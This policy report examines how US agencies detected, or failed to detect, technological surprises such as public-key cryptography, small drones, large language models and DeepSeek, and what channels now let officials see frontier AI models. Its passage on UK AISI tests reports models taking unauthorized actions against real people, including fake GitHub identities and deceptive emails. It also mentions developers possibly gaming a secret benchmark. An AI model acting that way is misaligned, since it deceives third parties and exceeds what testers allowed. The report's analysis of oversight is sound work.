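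On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts canceled (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office to match its new priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

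It is not clear whether the department did so. An official Department of Defense (2026) list of senior posts, dated June, includes Net Assessment among the former and disestablished posts. According to the *Office of Net Assessment* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia page, the office is operating again with a smaller budget. The official list is better evidence, but it covers senior positions, so a reduced office could still exist under a more junior head.

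Several offices now share the work of watching technology. DIA tracks foreign militaries, the Pentagon's research and engineering office chooses the critical technology areas, the Defense Technology Security Administration and the Commerce Department review exports, and CAISI and the NSA test AI models. Participants at a 2009 National Academies symposium thought the government was "not adequately staffed, networked, or integrated to avert technology surprise". Dividing the work among so many offices makes these problems hard to fix.

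China has a much larger system for reading other countries' science. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, founded in 1956, leads a network of national, ministerial and provincial institutes that collect, translate and analyze foreign papers, patents and technical standards. Ministries, laboratories and companies use the results to decide what to research, copy or buy. The United States has similar analysts, but its intelligence agencies have traditionally valued secret sources more than open ones. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University, proposed in 2021 that Washington set up a national center for this work.

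The Chinese institutes mostly help their readers catch up with foreign technology, which is easier than predicting it. They benefit greatly because the people who ask for an analysis often have a research program ready to use it. But they depend on published work as much as American analysts do, and they learn less from open sources when foreign companies stop publishing.

### Why the forecasts age

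Groups of experts take a long time to agree, especially when they are volunteers with other jobs. One working-group chair on the Militarily Critical Technologies List defined "militarily critical" for the group, while other chairs let each member decide. The Pentagon offices that checked the drafts weren't told what had changed since the last version. Officials who protect weapons from reverse engineering said that some entries were already out of date when the program published them. Groups that have to agree also settle on cautious, general wording, and several officials told GAO that entries precise enough to be useful would have to be secret.

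Experts also have little reason to take anything off a list, because they will look foolish if an enemy later uses a technology they removed. The chair of the electronics group admitted that the list still included microprocessors that the Commerce Department no longer controlled. Readers who find ordinary computer chips among the dangerous technologies will reasonably stop consulting the list and miss the entries that matter.

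The export engineers' informal network of experts didn't have this problem, because each new license application gave them a reason to ask what was current. An official from the list program objected that such a network keeps no record of its reasons and may judge similar cases differently. The objection is fair, and a network also loses knowledge whenever somebody retires. But for early warning, a current opinion from an engineer who has to make a decision this month is more useful than a consistent record of what experts thought in 1996.

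Neither lists nor networks help much if nobody outside a company knows what it is doing. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) are more optimistic. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, they argue that papers, patents and commercial activity give "ample early warning" of new technologies, and that the hard part is working out which ones matter. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose 2025 model shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. They recommend continuously scanning public sources, with language models to speed up the work. Automated scanning should work much better now than it did for FUSE.

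The argument is convincing for fields where people still publish. It is weaker for the leading American AI companies, which have stopped disclosing even the size of several of their largest models. An analyst in Washington can probably learn more from public sources about how a Chinese laboratory trained its newest model than about how OpenAI or Anthropic trained theirs.

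## When did these channels warn in time, and when did they fail?

US agencies had some information about all five technologies in this section before the technologies caused trouble. But a warning got through all four steps only once, when the NSA called on agencies to prepare for quantum computers that could break their encryption. In the other four cases, people misjudged the information, or nobody with the power to act did so in time.

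### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. It now protects most shopping and banking on the internet.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key encryption in 1970, and two colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, had found practical methods by 1974. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997, but the NSA knew about the work, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history center.

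In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the same idea at a computer conference, but did not yet have a working method. In a classified paper that July, Ellis confirmed that the idea was sound but judged that the two had little notion of how to make it work. A month later Diffie and Hellman had a method, based on the same mathematical problem as Williamson's. On October 15 Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, wrote a memo recording that the technique was no longer secret.

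Ellis was as well placed as anyone to judge this, since he knew that the idea worked and roughly how, but he still misjudged how long two outsiders would need.

The NSA also missed a chance to foresee RSA, which became the best-known public-key system. The agency reviewed National Science Foundation grant applications that touched on codes, and it approved one from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Researchers often don't know what they will find when they apply for a grant, so even an expert reader can learn little from the application.

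The NSA then tried to restrict the research. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that its authors might be breaking arms export law. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which areas of research to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, and Hellman presented the new work at a symposium that October. By then *Scientific American* had described RSA, and 7,000 people had written to MIT for the technical report.

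Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director that summer, asked an internal panel what to do. The panel offered three choices: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. Inman sought a law, but the proposal was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history. Researchers did agree to submit papers for voluntary review before publication, and the arrangement lasted about ten years before the spread of cryptography overwhelmed it.

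The NSA had more success behind the scenes. It got the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the agency. It also asked IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard, a code for banks and businesses, from 64 bits to 48. IBM agreed to 56, which made the code easier to break than a 64-bit key would have.

Inman learned the most by visiting researchers in California. They told him that businesses were connecting their computers and would need encryption that the government was not going to provide. The NSA had not been thinking about this need. It had seen public-key cryptography mainly as a threat to its ability to read foreign messages. In 1979 one of its mathematicians, Robert Kibler, predicted that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded".

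The damage came much more slowly than the NSA feared, because few people outside governments wanted encryption at first and those who used it made mistakes. The agency therefore had several years to act, but it spent them on the wrong problem. Inman later said that, if he could decide again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak commercial security can cause.

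### Quantum computers and encryption

Public-key systems rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Such a machine would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster. Nobody had built one then, and there is no public sign that anyone has since.

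In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would begin moving to algorithms that can resist a quantum computer "in the not too distant future" (NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*). It had spent years urging agencies to adopt elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method that a quantum computer could also break. Its *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ* explained that offices that had not yet made that upgrade could skip it to avoid replacing their equipment twice.

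The announcement surprised cryptographers. According to Pomcor's *NSA's FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B*, two of them, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, discussed six theories about its timing, including that the NSA wanted to mislead Russia and China. A commentator on Lawfare, a national security site, guessed that a practical quantum computer was 30 to 40 years away but agreed that it was time to start thinking about one.

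The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's encryption standards, asked the world's cryptographers for replacements in December 2016. It accepted 69 candidates and let anyone attack them in public. In 2022, before agencies had installed it, two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary processor. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. The NSA had already told operators of national security systems that new equipment would have to support the new algorithms from January 1, 2027.

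This warning worked because the NSA needed nothing from a company. Shor had published the result, and the agency employs many mathematicians who could judge it. The NSA also sets the rules for the government's most sensitive networks, so the people who understood the danger worked in the same organization as those who could act on it. Work on the remedy could also begin long before the threat existed.

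Even so, the NSA's call came 21 years after Shor's discovery, and the switch is far from complete. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster and to make their algorithms easier to replace (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Part of the harm has already begun, because an adversary can read the messages it stores now once it has a quantum computer.

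The preparation has also had an unexpected benefit, because the new algorithms do not share the weaknesses that AI models found in some older ones in 2026.

### Small commercial drones

In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI started selling the Phantom, a small, ready-to-fly drone that could carry a camera and cost about $700. Anyone at the Pentagon could have bought one. Eight years earlier, a National Research Council committee had warned the Defense Intelligence Agency about tiny aircraft made from commercial parts. The military had also tested defenses against drones in an annual exercise, Black Dart, since 2002, but for most of those years the exercise concentrated on larger drones.

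The Islamic State was using small drones by August 2014, when it published video filmed from one before its assault on a Syrian air base. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq brought down one of the group's drones and took it away to examine, and it exploded, killing two of them. By early 2017 the group was regularly dropping grenades from drones on Iraqi troops in Mosul.

That May, General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, said commercial drones had been the most daunting problem of the past year. On one day in Mosul, about 70 had been in the air. For a time the Islamic State had controlled the airspace just above the battlefield, even though US aircraft dominated the sky higher up, and American and allied troops could respond only with small arms.

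The Pentagon's spending followed the attacks. In July 2016 it asked Congress for $20 million to counter small drones. A year later it was running an emergency program worth about $700 million. But each military service was also developing its own defenses. The defense secretary did not put the Army in charge of coordinating them until November 2019, nearly seven years after the Phantom went on sale and five years after the Islamic State's first video.

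The threat from small drones was foreseeable without espionage or a stake in DJI. People in the military also understood it, at least in general terms. But no single office was responsible for small drones, so no one had to turn the warnings into a budget request.

The Pentagon couldn't have known from a warning in 2005 which defenses to buy, and jammers bought that early might have been useless against the drones of 2016. That is a reasonable excuse for not building a large stockpile, but not for having so little to send to Mosul two years after the first video.

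### Large language models

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the Pentagon, finished a study of AI. The group was impressed by deep learning but said that nobody could yet make such systems reliable enough for many military uses. It thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most tasks a person can, was not a rapidly advancing field, and recommended that the Pentagon spend only modestly on that field.

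Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer. The companies that built on it told the public a great deal at first. In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that wrote convincing paragraphs, and delayed releasing the full version because people might misuse it. In May 2020, it described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. Readers of the two papers could see that making the models bigger had made them much more capable.

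The official advisers of the time paid more attention to adopting AI than to what companies might build next. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission said that the country was not prepared for the AI era and that the Pentagon should be ready to use AI widely by 2025. The commission foresaw some dangers, including AI that helps people launch cyberattacks or engineer pathogens. But it did not warn that, within two years, companies would be offering the public a single general-purpose model that could write essays, explain chemistry and produce computer code.

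Two months before that report, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, published *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021). In it, a task force of former senior officials found the intelligence agencies "flatly behind the technology curve". The task force recommended that the agencies double the number of staff who collect intelligence on foreign science and technology, and create a group to assess adversaries' emerging technologies. The proposals were sensible, but they concerned other countries, and the companies building the largest language models were American.

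A few officials did understand the importance of computing power to AI early. Ben Buchanan, who later became President Biden's special adviser on AI, had written as a professor that it mattered more than data, and he was one of several people who joined the administration believing this. In October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said he was proud to have taken some of the biggest steps "before the whole world woke up".

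This was real lead time, and it began with people outside government who read public research and then got jobs where they could act on it. It is less clear how much the officials who wrote the policy had language models in mind. Interviewed for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan declined to speak for the others. The official reason for the controls was that China was using American chips to modernize its military.

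The Pentagon took longer to react to the models themselves. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. On August 10, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to work out how the department should use generative AI. That was more than six years after the transformer paper and three years after GPT-3. Hicks had been the senior adviser to the CSIS task force, so she had known about the wider problem since at least 2020.

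Long experience may have been part of the reason. Buchanan said that when asked about AI, Pentagon officials would correctly reply that they had been "doing AI for a long time". They had paid for much of the early research and were already using programs that learned specific tasks from labeled examples. Buchanan called that good but not enough, because the department also had to keep up with the shift to large general-purpose models.

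Progress since then has been much faster than JASON expected. By the end of 2026, general-purpose models could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Pentagon has become an eager customer. In December 2025 it chose Google's Gemini for GenAI.mil, which is open to about three million staff (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees*, 2025). In May 2026 it announced partnerships with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Fortune, 2026).

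### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025 (FDD's *'AI's Sputnik Moment'*, 2025). The company said R1 matched leading American models on important tests and had cost far less to build. A week later, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value in one day. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". According to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), the administration looked as surprised as investors.

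Military personnel started downloading an earlier version of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in the fall of 2024, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star. Security teams didn't object because they hadn't realized the code came from China. After R1 came out, Pentagon employees connected their work computers to DeepSeek's servers in China for at least two days before the department's network managers moved to block the site. Some could still reach it the next day.

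The people who downloaded the code could see what it did, but they were just trying out a tool, and nobody had asked them to report on foreign technology. The security teams were looking for software that might leak data. Neither group had any reason to tell a senior official that a Chinese company was catching up with OpenAI.

People outside government who followed AI closely had known about DeepSeek for some time. In a Hoover Institution (2025) interview, the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart said that DeepSeek had surprised the CIA but none of Stanford's AI faculty, who had been following it for a couple of years. Brian Chau, who writes about AI policy for From the New World, never heard anyone in Washington mention DeepSeek in 2024. He thinks common knowledge in the industry takes about two years to reach Washington.

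According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, intelligence analysts must go through a burdensome approval process before contacting people in American companies, because the agencies treat such conversations as intelligence collection.

OpenAI had told members of the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI (The Washington Times, 2025). The estimate was reasonable, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1, the model that R1 was said to match, in September 2024, a little over four months before R1. Officials had therefore heard that the lead was short, but they apparently did not conclude that a Chinese company could close it.

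Even after DeepSeek's release, officials were not sure what it meant. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" (Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*, 2025). In February senators asked the Pentagon how many employees had connected to Chinese servers and whether it had deleted the app from all its devices, according to Senator Budd's office (2025). These were proper security questions, but the answers would not help anyone notice the next model of this kind.

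Zegart called the episode a "near miss" because the surprise did not give China a permanent advantage over the United States. The chip controls may have helped. DeepSeek said getting chips was its biggest bottleneck, though one researcher told Meyer the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train models by only 10 to 15%.

### Where the warnings broke down

| Case | Did someone in government see it? | Did they understand it? | Did the news reach someone able to act? | Was there time left? |
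|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Yes, years before the public | Partly; the NSA misjudged the researchers' speed and the commercial need | Yes, the NSA's director | Too late to keep it secret, but enough to improve commercial security |
| Quantum computers | Yes, from published research | Yes | Yes, the NSA itself | Yes, though the switch is unfinished |
| Small drones | Yes, they were on sale | Yes, in general terms | Not to anyone with clear responsibility | Yes, but the Pentagon let it pass |
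| Large language models | Yes, from published research | A few officials did; most advisers did not | Yes for chip exports, but late for the Pentagon's own use | Yes for chip exports; otherwise mostly lost |
| DeepSeek | Yes, military staff had downloaded it | No | Apparently not | No |

In three of the five cases, agencies first failed at understanding what they had seen. In the drone case, they first failed at acting on it. Failing to see the technology was not the main problem in any case, and only the quantum warning succeeded at every stage.

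People failed to understand for different reasons. Ellis knew the technology but not the people working on it. Pentagon officials knew an older kind of AI, which may have misled them. The staff who downloaded DeepSeek's code had a different job.

But these cases make detection look easier than it usually is, because all five technologies were in journals, in shops or online before they caused trouble. None of them shows whether an agency could discover something a company was keeping secret. The closest case was Rivest's grant proposal, which the NSA read without recognizing the danger.

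### Hidden successes and hindsight

Intelligence officers often point out that the public hears about their failures while their successes stay secret, and they are sometimes right. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist a powerful method of attack that academics did not discover until around 1990. The NSA already knew about the method and asked IBM to keep quiet, and one of the designers revealed this only in 1994. Critics who accused the NSA of weakening the code were right, because it had shortened the key, but they could not have known that the code was also protected against this attack.

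The NSA's secret history of the Cold War, partly released in 2008, contains another example. US intelligence agencies gave "specific warning" of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ten days before it began in December 1979, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008). The reviews that followed all called this a success.

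The same history also includes failures that were kept secret. Intercepted messages gave no sign of Soviet missiles in Cuba before a spy plane photographed them in 1962. In April 1975, the American ambassador in Saigon dismissed intercepts showing that North Vietnam was about to attack the city because he thought they were a trick. The city fell within days. Both cases concerned military moves rather than inventions, but the Saigon warning failed in a familiar way, because the person who could have acted on it misunderstood it.

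Classified reports don't always give better warning than public sources. Fortune (2023) reported that congressional reviewers read the classified reports on Covid-19 from December 2019 and January 2020 and found that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts.

An agency can also hide what it saw more easily than what it did. GCHQ's disclosure in 1997 proved that it had invented public-key cryptography first, but didn't change what had happened in the meantime. Inman claimed, without ever proving it, that the NSA had known the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but the agency's restrictions failed whether or not he was right. Protecting millions of computers or equipping an army against drones requires public standards, orders and budgets. Analysts may well have written a secret paper on DeepSeek in 2024, but if it had reached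 the people who run the Pentagon's networks, they would probably have blocked the site before their colleagues started using it.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. The Cipher Brief finds signs of DeepSeek's promise in Chinese press profiles from 2023, but acknowledges that it has the benefit of hindsight. It argues that analysts could have narrowed their search by starting from China's AI policies. Those would have pointed them to DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, which helps AI developers pay for computing. Even within a narrower search, though, analysts would have found Chinese newspapers praising a lot of start-ups. A fairer test is what well-informed people thought before the surprise.

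The DeepSeek and drone cases pass this test, since Stanford's computer scientists were already following the company and the National Research Council had warned in writing about small aircraft. JASON's 2017 judgment is much easier to forgive, because most computer scientists then agreed with it. Even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular. The Pentagon's inaction between GPT-3 and Task Force Lima is harder to excuse, because by then officials could have tried the model and did not have to predict anything.

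We also can't infer much from one success in five cases about how often warnings succeed in general, because all five technologies turned out to matter. A list of surprises leaves out the many inventions that worried somebody but never became important. Kibler's fears in 1979 were nearly a false alarm of that kind. If the NSA had succeeded in restricting cryptography in response, companies would have had weaker protection when they started doing business on the internet.

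## What can the US government see of frontier AI models today?

Unlike those five technologies, a frontier model could cause trouble before the public knows it exists, because a company can train one and use it internally without telling anyone outside. US officials usually see the leading American models shortly before release, because the developers agree to show them. For about a year, until January 2025, the federal government could also demand reports on the largest training runs. The reports that are still compulsory go to state governments.

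### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting rule used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. A company had to report if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

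Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the work from theft, and who held the finished model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports that looked six months ahead, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind these requirements on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

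The requirement to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations is the only federal channel that has combined a legal duty to report with information about models not yet built. If it had worked well, officials could have heard about a worrying training run months before anyone could use the resulting model. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Few if any models on sale in 2024 had used 10²⁶ operations, so the reports probably dealt more with planned models than with released ones. The government did not publish the reports, and there is no public evidence that any of them led an official to act.

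### Testing agreements with CAISI

Biden's order also led the Commerce Department to set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. Its NIST page now uses a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed because an order of September 29, 2026, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

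OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among the companies named. The agreements let CAISI test models before deployment and keep studying them after release. CAISI does unclassified work and concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including DeepSeek's.

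The institute published its first pre-deployment test in November 2024, which it ran with its British counterpart on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers measured the model's skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and checked whether its safeguards could be bypassed.

CAISI is good at the second step of early warning, understanding what it sees. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But its budget this year is about $15 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every six hours in the second quarter, and no one in government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it in June, but its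 results apparently had little influence on that decision.

It has also had a bad year as an institution:

- In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.
- In May the Commerce Department took down the web page about the three new agreements without explaining why, as ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported.
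- In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.
- Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

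In November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' copy of the story, *AP sources* (2026), adds that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story presents this as a threat to CAISI's independence, and it may be one, since testers who answer to political staff could feel pressure to soften a result. But it also gives testers a more direct line to people who can act on their results.

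### Executive Order 14409

The order that interrupted CAISI's reports is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the full text. Section 3 sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it.
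2. The NSA director decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Those models are covered frontier models.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
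4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gives officials two days has still taken part. The 30 days run back from the release to trusted partners, which normally comes before the public release. Many news accounts describe the period as 30 days before release, which makes it sound later than it is under the text.

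Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, since Congress could still require licenses. The government also used its separate export control powers against Anthropic's models that same month.

The order names NIST's director only as someone to consult, and it doesn't mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service sees an advantage in the arrangement, because agencies could find a model's offensive uses before the public gets the model. It also says the plan could fail if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about many models, which could attract spies.

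The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA is a sensible judge because it probably knows more about hacking than any other agency. But when it warned about quantum computers, it could require the owners of sensitive networks to prepare. Under this order, it can label a model but can't delay its release.

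### Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the government's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service quotes its aim to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The systems that agencies adopt must be reliable, steerable and controllable, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also requires clear lines of accountability.

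The memorandum also tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect their data centers and advanced AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this as guarding frontier models from foreign adversaries. The help could include joint testing and shared information, so officials may learn a good deal about how a company works. But they will be looking mainly for ways an outsider could steal a model, and won't necessarily learn what the model can do.

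### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it on August 4 with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not publish it, although the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration didn't have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified.

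The public knows about the framework from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it covers only closed models that are among the most capable and could endanger national security, but that it doesn't specify how to judge either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would review each model while the company kept it in a high-security environment, logged everyone who used it and limited its own employees' access. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, so the officials are giving up some of the time the order offered them.

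There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or to score just below the threshold, but that argument doesn't apply to the procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" can't regulate such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look government-approved.

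CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare on October 13, also said it was unreleased, and listed among the unknowns which models it covers and who has access to it.

Developers show some models to officials. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available in advance. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the program (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the NSA is to that goal or which developers are not taking part.

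### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the president gave part of the job to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton would lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force is meant to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards.

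The task force started work by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The instruction appears to rest on the accord and on political pressure, since no federal law now requires such reports. Even so, the task force is probably better placed to receive a warning than any previous government recipient, because the Director of National Intelligence can brief the president and instruct the intelligence agencies.

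### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize their assessments when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These incidents include a model helping with biological weapons, carrying out a cyberattack largely by itself, or escaping its developer's control.

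Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of internal deployment, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois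 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state. These auditors could see things inside a company that federal testers have no right to see.

Most of what the states receive still provides poor early warning. A framework describes how a company intends to look for danger, and an incident report normally arrives after something has gone wrong. If a model in a laboratory is found to be extremely good at designing pathogens, that is not by itself an incident. The summaries of internal risk are more useful, but the company writes them, and they go to an office that usually handles earthquakes and wildfires. California may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. Congress could also override the state laws, although one draft bill that would have done so stalled this year, partly because of that provision.

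### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same job as CAISI and also lacks regulatory powers. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is striking because the models were built in the United States, though CAISI may have reported findings privately. AISI also has closer links to people who can act on its findings. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's cybersecurity agency.

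In its July tests, AISI gave models internet access and switched off key safeguards to see how well they could hack. The models also did something the tests weren't designed to measure: they took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and that the researchers still don't fully understand why. The episode is a good reason to let testers explore beyond a fixed benchmark, and to watch them more closely while they do it.

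British access may now be shrinking. AISI will reportedly not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models, and this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Conner asks whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Washington has cut off one of its own sources of information about these models, because CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and testing.

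### What each channel covers

| Channel | What it shows | At what moment | Compulsory for companies? | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting rule (ended January 2025) | Training plans, security, companies' own test results | From the planning stage | Yes | Biological, cyber, self-copying and others |
| CAISI agreements | Results of the government's own tests | Before and after release | No | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical |
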